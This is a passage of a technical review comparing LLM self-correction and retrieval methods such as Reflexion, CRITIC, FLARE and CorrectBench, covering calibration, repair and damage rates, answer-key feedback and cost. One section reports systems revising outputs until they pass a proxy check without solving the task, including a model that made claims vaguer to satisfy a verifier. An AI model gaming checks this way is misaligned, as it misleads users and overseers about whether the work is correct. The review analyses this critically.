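score = (4*p*_A + 3*p*_B + 2*p*_C + *p*_D) / 10

This value always lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so it does not estimate the chance that the answer is right, but that does not affect the AUROC, which the table gives for each method.

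| Signal | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Average token probability | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.668 | 0.731 | 0.713 |
| CRITIC with search | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.831 |

The lowest token probability was the best of the three probability measures on every dataset, which supports FLARE's use of it. But given a right answer and a wrong one, it scored the wrong answer higher about a quarter of the time, compared with 17–19% for CRITIC.

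Agreement among 20 sampled answers did as well as CRITIC on HotpotQA without any outside information, but not on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that HotpotQA questions take several steps, which gives an unsure model more chances to reach different answers. If a model has learned a single false fact, it may repeat it in all 20 samples, and agreement would then miss the error.

A signal that ranks answers well can still be of little use for deciding which ones to accept. On TriviaQA, 86.4% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have worked almost as well as CRITIC, which judged 88.2% correctly, and better than self-evaluation, which judged 83.8% correctly. CRITIC was much more useful on HotpotQA, where only 40.9% of the answers were right. It judged 76.5% of them correctly, compared with 59.1% for rejecting every answer.

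These scores are only a rough guide to FLARE because it checks single sentences rather than complete answers. They also come from one model, and token probabilities can mean something quite different in another model.

### FLARE's threshold on other models

Jiang and colleagues chose FLARE's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 for text-davinci-003, on the assumption that large models are well calibrated.

In *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Cheng and colleagues needed much lower thresholds for Llama 2 chat models, 0.006 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 for the 13-billion-parameter one. At 0.006, the system searches only if the model gives some token a probability below 0.6%. The researchers suspected the chat models were poorly calibrated. Text length may also have contributed, since a whole answer is more likely than a single sentence to contain an improbable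 token.

FLARE's trigger did little better than guessing, even though Cheng and colleagues chose its thresholds on the test itself, which should have favoured FLARE. One part of the test measured whether the system searched for facts the model did not know and skipped the search for facts it did know. A fact counted as known if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts. FLARE made the right decision 53.6% of the time with the smaller model and 54.6% with the larger one.

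The researchers' own method, which uses small classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, scored 72.3% and 73.8%. FLARE's trigger therefore missed information about the models' knowledge that was present in their hidden states.

FLARE also searched at the wrong times in ordinary question answering. With the larger model, it searched on 61.2% of GSM8K problems, which need no outside facts, and on 60.9% of TAQA questions, whose answers change over time. On GSM8K, accuracy was 38.1% with FLARE and 40.6% without any searches. On TAQA, FLARE raised accuracy from 11.1% to 25.4%, but searching on every question would have raised it to 34.2%.

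The trigger was more selective on DROP, a dataset that supplies a passage containing the information for each question. There it set off a search only 17.5% of the time.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-reasoned answer, so this training can make the model overconfident.

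In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less between answers, which makes it harder to find a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, but overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, counting only groups in which confidence was higher. The AUROC of token-based confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

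On all three programming benchmarks, overconfidence increased, but so did AUROC, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. The training therefore inflated confidence in both areas, but did not always make confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for overconfidence. The expected reward is the total probability that the model assigns to correct solutions, so it is highest when one correct solution has a probability of 1. The model may then be just as confident on a similar problem that it gets wrong. But the reward would be the same if several correct solutions shared that probability, so it allows this extreme confidence without requiring it.

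In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA. The average token probability of each final answer separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. But when this probability was used as the model's confidence, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.36. Since 63% of the answers were right, the average confidence was apparently close to 0.99.

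According to the researchers, the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the final answer repeats something already in its own text, and its tokens have a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong. With such a model, a threshold of 0.8 would probably trigger very few searches at the final answer, and a useful threshold might have to be very close to 1. The Llama 2 chat models needed a lower threshold instead, so a threshold chosen for one model can be useless for another.

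One remedy is to train models to state their confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues do this with the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, but with a confidence of 0.2 it earns only −0.04. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

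On HotpotQA, this training method reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy hardly changed. On six datasets not used in training, the average calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

Ma and colleagues found that using a combined reward for reasoning and stated confidence reduced accuracy on mathematics. When they rewarded the two separately, average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for the combined reward.

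*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model by rewarding right answers that agree with its other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them. This should make agreement a more reliable signal of correctness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often state too narrow a range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. Training them first to use a wider range improved calibration in tests on 16 benchmarks.

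Stated confidence could be useful for models that do not return token probabilities. But in the methods of Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, the model states its confidence only after finishing its answer. Stated confidence would therefore be easier to use for deciding whether to check a finished draft, as in CRITIC, than for triggering FLARE's searches.

### Which kinds of error CRITIC repaired

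Gou and colleagues also took 100 random HotpotQA cases and classified by hand the failures in the first drafts and in CRITIC's answers. The percentages in each column of the table add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of the failures rather than of all answers.

| Type of failure | First draft | After CRITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, including misread evidence | 36 | 7 |
| Faulty reasoning | 5 | 10 |
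| Answer to a different question | 9 | 7 |
| Refusal for lack of evidence | 2 | 12 |
| Empty or unfinished answer | 18 | 5 |
| Right draft that CRITIC made wrong | – | 10 |
| Right answer that did not match the dataset's label | 29 | 49 |

With CRITIC, hallucinations fell from 36% to 7% of wrong answers. The total number of wrong answers also fell, so the number of hallucinations probably fell by an even larger proportion. The remaining hallucinations came from searches that found nothing useful or from evidence that the model misunderstood.

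The increase in faulty reasoning from 5% to 10% is less clear, because when one type of failure becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share even if their numbers stay the same. The increase in refusals is too large to explain this way. Gou and colleagues consider a refusal appropriate when the model cannot find enough evidence. It may be better for a user than a false answer, but the benchmark counts both as wrong.

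For GSM8K, the researchers classified all 363 wrong first programs in the test set.

| Error in the first program | Number | Repaired | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 281 | 75 | 26.7 |
| Unreasonable output | 61 | 35 | 57.4 |
| Syntax error | 17 | 6 | 35.3 |
| Runtime error | 4 | 1 | 25.0 |

CRITIC did best with unreasonable outputs, such as a negative number when the answer can't be negative. It did less well with reasoning errors, such as leaving out one of the problem's conditions, because these often produce a plausible number.

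Syntax and runtime errors are the easiest to detect because the program crashes, but CRITIC repaired only 7 of the 21 programs with these errors. A program that no longer crashes may still calculate the wrong thing.

CRITIC repaired 75 reasoning errors, more than all other types of error combined. The interpreter's feedback probably contributed little to these repairs, since ChatGPT improved almost as much on GSM8K when it revised its programs without that feedback.

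### Passing a check without solving the task

Every check is a proxy for what the user wants. Passing a set of tests is a proxy for a working program, and a matching search result is a proxy for a true answer. When a system revises an output until it passes the check, the output may still fail to solve the task.

When a system submits the first program that passes its tests, each extra attempt is another opportunity for a wrong program to pass by chance. If a weak set of tests passes 10% of wrong programs and a model writes five wrong programs in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, assuming the results are independent. In practice, successive programs are often similar, so the increase may be smaller.

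A revision can make an output more likely to pass a check without making it more correct. In the 2026 study of cardiology answers, the model sometimes satisfied the verifier by making a claim vaguer. Developers can look for this by testing the final outputs with a check that the system did not use during revision.

### Errors and methods compared

In a long task, an early mistake may have no visible effect until many actions later. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent may falsely believe that it is holding an item. Reflexion's rule detects only the consequences of this belief, such as repeated failed actions, so the reflection must then identify the original mistake. The rate of such hallucinations settled at 22% for the baseline agent but fell to almost zero with Reflexion.

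Misleading sources are a particular problem for CRITIC and FLARE because both use search results as evidence. On WebQuestions, a dataset of factual questions, Cheng and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 2 chat model answered 59.8% correctly without searching, 55.5% with FLARE and 54.0% when it always searched. They suggest that incorrect documents interfered with what the model already knew. On TriviaQA, always searching raised the score from 62.2% to 68.7%, so the effect of searching depends on the questions and the documents.

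The table compares how the original methods handle seven kinds of error. "Measured" means an experiment provides evidence about that kind of error, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works.

| Error | Reflexion | CRITIC | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crash | Detected by running the program (measured) | Detected by running the program, but only 7 of 21 repaired (measured) | Missed, because FLARE runs no code (inferred) |
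| Failed test | Detected if the model writes a suitable test; 1–16% of passes were false (measured) | Missed unless the output looks unreasonable, because CRITIC runs no tests (inferred) | Missed, because FLARE runs no code (inferred) |
| Confident false fact | Missed unless the evaluator has the right answer (inferred) | Often detected; hallucinations fell from 36% to 7% of failures (measured for all hallucinations, confident or not) | Missed if every token is above the threshold (inferred) |
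| Outdated fact | Missed unless the evaluator has current information (inferred) | Detected if the search finds a current source (inferred, with one published example) | Often missed; no search for 36–39% of TAQA questions (measured) |
| Faulty inference from true facts | Detected if the evaluator has the right answer (measured) | Mostly missed; 26.7% of reasoning errors repaired on GSM8K (measured) | Missed unless a token has a low probability, and documents may not help (inferred) |
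| Early wrong action in a long task | Detected after the trial fails (measured) | Detected only after the task is finished, if at all (inferred) | Missed, because FLARE checks text rather than actions (inferred) |
| Misleading source | Missed unless the resulting answer fails the evaluation (inferred) | Missed unless another search contradicts it (inferred) | Missed; accuracy on WebQuestions fell when FLARE searched (measured) |

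## Repaired and spoiled answers, and the effect of knowing the correct answer

A revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Whether revising improves a system's overall accuracy depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right to begin with.

### Counting repairs and damage

Let *a* be the initial accuracy, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and *d* the damage rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). At first, a share 1 − *a* of all answers is wrong, and revision repairs a share *r* of these. The remaining share *a* is right, and revision spoils a share *d* of these. So

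new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*

Gou and colleagues published the counts for CRITIC's run with ChatGPT on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The first programs were right for 956 problems and wrong for 363. CRITIC repaired 117 of the wrong answers, most of them reasoning errors, and spoiled 41 of the right ones. This gives *a* = 956/1,319 = 0.725, *r* = 117/363 = 0.322 and *d* = 41/956 = 0.043, so the new accuracy is

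0.725 + 0.275 × 0.322 − 0.725 × 0.043 = 0.782

On net, CRITIC answered 76 more problems correctly, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. It spoiled fewer than one in twenty right answers, but those losses cancelled about a third of its repairs.

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ad*, which means that

*r*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If half of the first answers are right, revision raises accuracy as long as the repair rate is higher than the damage rate. If 72.5% are right, the repair rate must be more than 2.6 times the damage rate. At 95.5%, GPT-4's initial score in the GSM8K experiment by Huang and colleagues, it must be more than 21 times the damage rate. In CRITIC's run, the repair rate was 7.5 times the damage rate.

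The same condition can be written as *a* < *r*/(*r* + *d*). With CRITIC's rates, the break-even initial accuracy is 88.3%. The table shows how accuracy would change at these rates for models with different initial accuracies.

| Initial accuracy (%) | Repaired (points) | Spoiled (points) | New accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 64.0 |
| 70 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 76.7 |
| 85 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 86.2 |
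| 95 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 92.5 |

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to spoil. As the table shows, a method that helped one model can therefore harm a better one. The table does not predict how a particular model will do, because the rates of repair and spoiling also vary between models. A stronger model may spoil fewer right answers, but its remaining errors may be harder to repair.

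Repeating the revision does not remove this limit. If the rates stayed the same every time, accuracy would level off at *r*/(*r* + *d*). Gou and colleagues found that the first two or three corrections usually brought most of the benefit.

### How an answer key raises the score

Oracle feedback reduces the damage rate to zero, because the system revises only wrong answers. The formula becomes

new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

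The score cannot fall, however bad the revisions are.

On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 78.2% when CRITIC revised every answer and 83.9% when it revised only the wrong ones. Leaving the right answers alone explains only part of the difference, because the same 117 repairs with no right answers spoiled would have given a score of 81.3%. To reach 83.9%, CRITIC must have repaired about 150 wrong answers, a repair rate of 41% instead of 32%.

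One likely reason is that a model without the answer key can repair an answer in one round and spoil it again in the next. It can also accept a wrong answer and stop. Having the key can prevent both errors. Chance may have contributed too, because the corrections used random sampling.

On the six question-answering and mathematics datasets, the answer key added between 4.0 and 7.6 points to ChatGPT's score. It helped most where revision otherwise did little. On TriviaQA, CRITIC gained 2.2 points without the key and 8.0 with it. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points without the key and gained 7.0 with it.

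Gou and colleagues also quote a more extreme case from Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output without tools. With Codex, an early programming model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.3% to 26.7% when Self-Refine revised every program. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when it revised only the wrong ones. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that Self-Refine works fairly well on these problems.

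Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA also used an answer key to decide which questions to retry. Shinn and colleagues wrote that Reflexion corrected mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is true of the model, which never saw the answer, but not of the system. With the text supplied, GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80%, so for every 100 questions, Reflexion repaired 12 of the 32 wrong answers and left the 68 right ones alone because the key marked them correct. If it had retried those too, spoiling about 18% of them would have cancelled the gain.

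Using the answer key to choose which questions to retry does not make the comparison with plain retries unfair, because the baseline agents also retried only the questions they had got wrong. This kind of experiment can test whether written lessons work better than retrying without them, but not how accurate the system would be for a user whose question has no known answer.

### The objection of Huang and colleagues

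Huang and colleagues argued that the improvements reported for Reflexion and for RCI, a similar method that uses self-feedback, depended on access to the correct answers. They pointed out that there is little reason to use a language model for a reasoning task if the correct answer is already available.

To test this, they first reproduced the gains with the answer key, then removed it so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They allowed up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The HotpotQA questions were the same 100 that Shinn and colleagues used, but without access to documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

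| Model | Dataset | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

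Every score rose with the answer key, but without it every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and its loss on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions, compared with 13 on GSM8K.

The largest drop in accuracy was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. If accuracy falls from *a* to *a*′, the model must have spoiled at least (*a* − *a*′)/*a* of its right answers, because any repairs would have offset some of the damage. GPT-3.5 had therefore spoiled at least half of its right answers after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

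The same dataset shows how little a gain with an answer key can prove. Each question has five options. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four options, and guessed again among the last three if that was wrong too, would correct half of the wrong answers. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, while the model's own revisions raised it to 89.7%. GPT-4's revisions reached only 85.5%, below the 91% that random guessing would have reached. GPT-4 tended to keep its first answer, which helps when that answer is right but prevents a repair when it is wrong.

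Two of the published GSM8K examples show how the same request can help or harm. In one, a host has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which subtracted them twice. When asked to find problems with its answer, it identified the error and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. In the other example, someone eats two yogurts a day at a price of four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75. When given the same request, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one.

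The wording of the request matters, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none produced a gain. The best of them almost eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's loss on GSM8K (91.0% instead of 91.5%). Llama 2 lost accuracy with all three, and its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds.

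A study can also exaggerate the benefit of revision by starting from a poor first answer. In one of the original Self-Refine tests, the model had to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. The feedback stage then pointed out the missing ones, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues told the model at the start to include all the concepts, its first answer covered 81.8% of them, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

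### Which signals are legitimate

Huang and colleagues' objection applies to oracle feedback and self-feedback, not to external feedback, which they recommend using wherever it is available. For example, if a programming problem comes with tests that specify what the program should do, the tests can show whether a program is correct, and the error messages can help the model fix it. They also cite CRITIC as evidence that tools help.

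Most of Reflexion's other experiments did not use an answer key during revision, and a real system could have signals like those from ALFWorld or the self-written tests. For example, a household robot may be able to detect that a lamp is on, and a company's software usually has tests.

Kamoi and colleagues built a classification on this distinction. They call set-ups with an answer key unrealistic, and they divide realistic ones into fair, where the first answer was as good as the available resources allowed, and unfair, where it was not.

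| Set-up | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion on HotpotQA | Unrealistic | The reference answer determines whether the agent retries |
| Reflexion on games and programming | Realistic and fair | The signal comes from the game or from running the program |
| CRITIC | Realistic and fair | It uses an interpreter or a search engine, and no answer key in its main setting |
| RARR | Realistic but unfair | It searches only when revising, although it could also have searched before answering |

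An unfair comparison can still show that the final answers are good, but not that revision was necessary, because using the same search at the start might have produced an equally good answer.

This criticism also applies to CRITIC's main question-answering results, where the model wrote its first drafts from memory. In a fairer test, Gou and colleagues had a ReAct agent search before answering and then used CRITIC to revise its answers, which usually improved them. With ChatGPT, the exact match score rose from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but fell from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. With text-davinci-003, it rose on all three datasets.

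Kamoi and colleagues concluded that revision works well with reliable external feedback, but that no major study up to May 2024 had shown it to work with prompted self-feedback on general tasks. They allowed exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. They believed that the main difficulty was producing reliable feedback and that models could usually use it once they had it.

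A check can be useful even if it is less reliable than an answer key. If a system revises only the outputs that fail the check, the break-even condition applies only to those outputs. GPT-4's first programs for MBPP in Python were right 80.1% of the time, so if Reflexion revised all of them, the repair rate would have to be at least four times the damage rate. Among the programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were right, so if Reflexion revised only those, the repair rate would have to be more than 1.4 times the damage rate. On HumanEval, 40% of the programs that failed the tests were right, so the repair rate would have to be more than 0.7 times the damage rate.

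Even a poor set of tests can therefore make revision much safer, because most correct programs pass and stay unchanged. But wrong programs that pass also stay unchanged, which lowers the repair rate. An answer key avoids both problems, so its results are best read as an upper limit for the same method with a realistic check.

### CorrectBench: a broader test in 2025

Most of these studies used a few models and one or two methods. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets. The main results are averages over nine models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have since replaced them all.

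The researchers tested Reflexion with and without external tools. They also tested Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them separately and then corrects the draft. The table shows how some of the methods changed the average score, in percentage points. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Method | HotpotQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
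|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score (%) | 80.8 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 |
| Reflexion with tools | +7.2 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| RARR | +4.7 | +18.3 | +2.5 | +7.7 |

Without tools, Reflexion lowered the accuracy of all nine models on HotpotQA. With tools, all except DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as the baseline. Tie and colleagues explain that weaker models got stuck without tools and kept giving wrong answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger models also lost accuracy without tools, including GPT-4o (17.7 points) and DeepSeek-V3 (14.1 points).

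The losses may not mean that Reflexion spoiled right answers, because the benchmark compares each method with a separate run using an ordinary prompt, and Reflexion's own first attempts may already have been worse. In the one Reflexion transcript that the researchers published, the system rejected two of the agent's three actions because they were calculations instead of valid commands. The transcript ends with a message to the agent that its answer is correct. If the other runs worked the same way, Reflexion's results include oracle feedback.

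Self-Refine and CoVe improved the average score on all four of these datasets without outside information, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. Newer models may be better at reviewing their own work. But the largest gains were on GPQA, where the average initial score was 18.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 7.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would have scored 25% if the models saw them. Some of the gain may have come from clearer or more complete answers instead of better reasoning.

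The summary table lists a 9.0-point loss for CRITIC on GSM8K, but the detailed results for the same nine models average 86.5% both before and after CRITIC. Five models lost accuracy, including Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 15.8 points, and four gained. QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, gained the most, at 27.4 points. The other eight models lost an average of 3.4 points. CRITIC's effect on GSM8K therefore varied greatly between models, and the detailed results do not support a general loss of nine points.

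Tie and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models gained little from correction. Their main evidence is DeepSeek-V3, which started at 95.1% on GSM8K and 89.3% on HotpotQA and so had little room to improve on either. On GPQA, where it started at 31.4%, CoVe and Self-Refine each raised its score by about 20 points. QwQ-32B gained more than 20 points from Reflexion with tools on both HotpotQA and GSM8K. But it started at only 63.4% on GSM8K, well below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests a problem with its first answers. They also tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but did not include them in the results by method.

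The samples included only about 100 questions from each dataset. For one model with a score near 80%, the standard error is about four points. The main results have no error bars, and averaging over nine models does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing them all on the same few questions. The drop for Reflexion without tools is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but differences of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

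In a separate test, Tie and colleagues directly measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones. They collected right and wrong answers from different models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them using CoVe or RARR. The last column of the table, calculated from these two rates, gives the initial accuracy above which revision would do more harm than good.

| Method | Dataset | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
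|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | GPQA | 31.6 | 8.1 | 80 |
| CoVe | AQUA (algebra) | 36.0 | 8.0 | 82 |
| CoVe | HotpotQA | 52.1 | 6.7 | 89 |
| RARR | GPQA | 30.7 | 5.5 | 85 |
| RARR | AQUA (algebra) | 49.3 | 4.3 | 92 |
| RARR | HotpotQA | 51.3 | 4.5 | 92 |

RARR, which searches for evidence, had a lower damage rate than CoVe on every dataset. Its repair rate was higher only on AQUA, so its advantage on the other two datasets came from spoiling fewer right answers.

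CoVe's rates also show the effect of initial accuracy. It repaired a much larger share of wrong answers on HotpotQA than on GPQA, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 88.3% on HotpotQA, almost exactly the break-even point, and at 32.3% on GPQA. The formula predicts gains of 0.2 points on HotpotQA and 19 points on GPQA, and the gains in the main experiment were 0.2 and 10.9 points. The formula correctly predicted a much larger gain on GPQA but overestimated its size, possibly because the rates came from other models' answers.

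### Models that do not use good feedback

An answer key can reduce the damage rate to zero by limiting revision to wrong answers, but it cannot raise the repair rate to 100%. When CRITIC used one on GSM8K problems, it still failed to repair more than half of the wrong answers. This is partly because the key shows which answers are wrong but not why. Better explanations of the mistakes should help, but they may not be enough.

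*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist even nearly perfect feedback. The study ruled out several possible causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find the mechanism. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest improvements. The study suggests that training may work better, either to make models more receptive to feedback or to improve the feedback itself.

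This qualifies Kamoi and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is producing the feedback. The 2026 experiment with exact word counts, described earlier, also found that some models could not act on correct information, although the strongest almost always could.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much feedback adds to a model's own ability to find and fix a problem. A large and a small model each revised flawed responses with and without feedback. The test included 1,000 naturalistic cases and 2,000 synthetic cases, which were made by introducing four types of flaw into responses to 500 difficult prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the revision fixed the problem.

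| Model | Cases | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Synthetic | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Small | Synthetic | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Large | Naturalistic | 70 | 89 |
| Small | Naturalistic | 26 | 53 |

Feedback helped both models, but it helped the small one more. The large model also resolved most problems without feedback, so a repair rate of 95.6%, taken alone, would greatly exaggerate the value of feedback. These figures measure only the repair of known problems, not how often either model would spoil a good response. In the naturalistic cases, 11% of the problems remained after the large model received feedback, and 47% remained after the small model did.

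## Cost, and comparison with simpler methods

Even when revision raises accuracy, it can be a poor choice if a simpler method does as well with less work. A developer could use the same number of model calls to generate new answers from scratch, or run one search before the model starts to write.

### How many model calls each method needs

Reflexion repeats whole trials. If each trial takes *T* actions, with one model call per action, and the agent goes through *K* trials, the total is

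calls = *KT* + (*K* − 1)

because the agent writes a reflection between one trial and the next. In ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues allowed 12 trials of about 30 actions, so a task the agent never solves can take 12 × 30 + 11 = 371 calls. Only 11 of these are for reflections, which makes reflecting nearly free in a long task. In programming, an attempt is a single program, so a reflection before each retry roughly doubles the calls that the retry needs. The model also writes tests for every problem, including those it solves at the first attempt.

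Retrying without reflections can take more trials if it fails more often. The Reflexion agent left only four of the 134 ALFWorld tasks unsolved and used 48 trials on them. The baseline left about a quarter unsolved, which would have taken about 400 trials, or 230 if the researchers had stopped after the seventh trial, when the baseline no longer improved. In the 2026 repeat with GPT-4o mini, though, the two methods solved almost the same number of tasks, so reflections would have saved few trials.

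CRITIC adds a check and a rewrite in each round, or 2*n* steps for *n* rounds. Answering questions takes more steps, because the model has to stop and continue for each search. It can search up to seven times per round, so one question can take 21 searches over three rounds. Gou and colleagues report that the added time grows linearly with the number of rounds. They found that correcting a mathematics program twice adds about twice the baseline time, which suggests that a round takes about as long as the first draft. Since two or three rounds bring most of the gain, they recommend a small number and note that even one can help.

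In CRITIC's question-answering experiments, even a correct draft went through two rounds of correction, because the loop ended early only if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. The tools were free. Gou and colleagues collected Google results with their own program, ran Python on their own computers and used Google's free Perspective API. A company that pays for each search would have higher costs.

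FLARE writes a temporary version of every sentence and rewrites those that trigger a search. For an answer of *m* sentences, of which a share *p* triggers a search, it needs about

*m*(1 + *p*) generations and *pm* searches

If FLARE writes a 10-sentence answer and half the sentences trigger a search (*p* = 0.5), it needs 15 generations and 5 searches, plus the search at the start. A system that searches only at the start needs one generation and one search. If FLARE writes questions as queries, it needs a further model call and a separate search for every uncertain span.

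FLARE discards much of the text it generates. The model produces 64 tokens for each temporary sentence, and the program keeps at most the first sentence. The ten temporary versions therefore take 640 tokens. If sentences average 25 tokens, the five versions that the program accepts use only 125 of these. It discards the other 515, about twice the length of the finished answer. Stopping the model at the end of each sentence would avoid most of this waste.

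### Reading the prompt again and waiting for searches

Before a model writes, it processes its prompt by calculating intermediate results for each token, which depend on that token and all the tokens before it. A server can store these results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same text. Adding text at the end leaves the stored results valid, but if the beginning changes, the model has to recalculate the results for everything after the change.

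FLARE puts search results before the user's question, whereas ReAct and CRITIC add them at the end of the text. Each time FLARE retrieves new documents, the model has to process the question and all the accepted sentences again, even though neither has changed. Jiang and colleagues chose this order for a fair comparison with earlier methods, which also used it.

Suppose the question and its worked examples take 1,000 tokens, each set of documents takes 500, and each sentence takes 25. To rewrite the sixth sentence, the model has to process 500 + 1,000 + 125 = 1,625 tokens. If the documents came last, it could reuse its results for 1,125 of these and process only the 500 new ones. Over ten sentences with five searches, a system that stores nothing would process about 19,000 prompt tokens, compared with 1,500 for a single search at the start. Models process prompt tokens much faster than they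 generate new ones, so the delay is smaller than one might expect from these numbers, but providers usually charge for prompt tokens too.

The model also has to stop writing during each search. According to Zhang and Pei, a search of an outside source typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, so five searches would add 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. In their own tests, a search took about 125 milliseconds and Llama 3.1 8B took 48 milliseconds to write each token. At that speed, rewriting a 25-token sentence takes 1.2 seconds, almost ten times as long as the search.

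FLARE took 6.8 seconds per answer in those tests, compared with 2.3 seconds for the model without retrieval and 6.4 for DRAGIN. It made 71 searches per 1,000 tokens, or about one every 14 tokens. The sentences may have been very short, since the original method searches at most once per sentence when it uses masked queries. Or this version may have searched several times for one sentence, as the original does when it writes a question for each uncertain span.

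### Reflexion against plain retries on HumanEval

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested whether elaborate programming agents do better than simple retries, and recorded what each system cost. Besides Reflexion, they ran two other agents: LDB, which debugs a program by following its values as it runs, and LATS, which explores many alternative programs in a branching search. They compared these agents with a single GPT-4 answer and three simple baselines:

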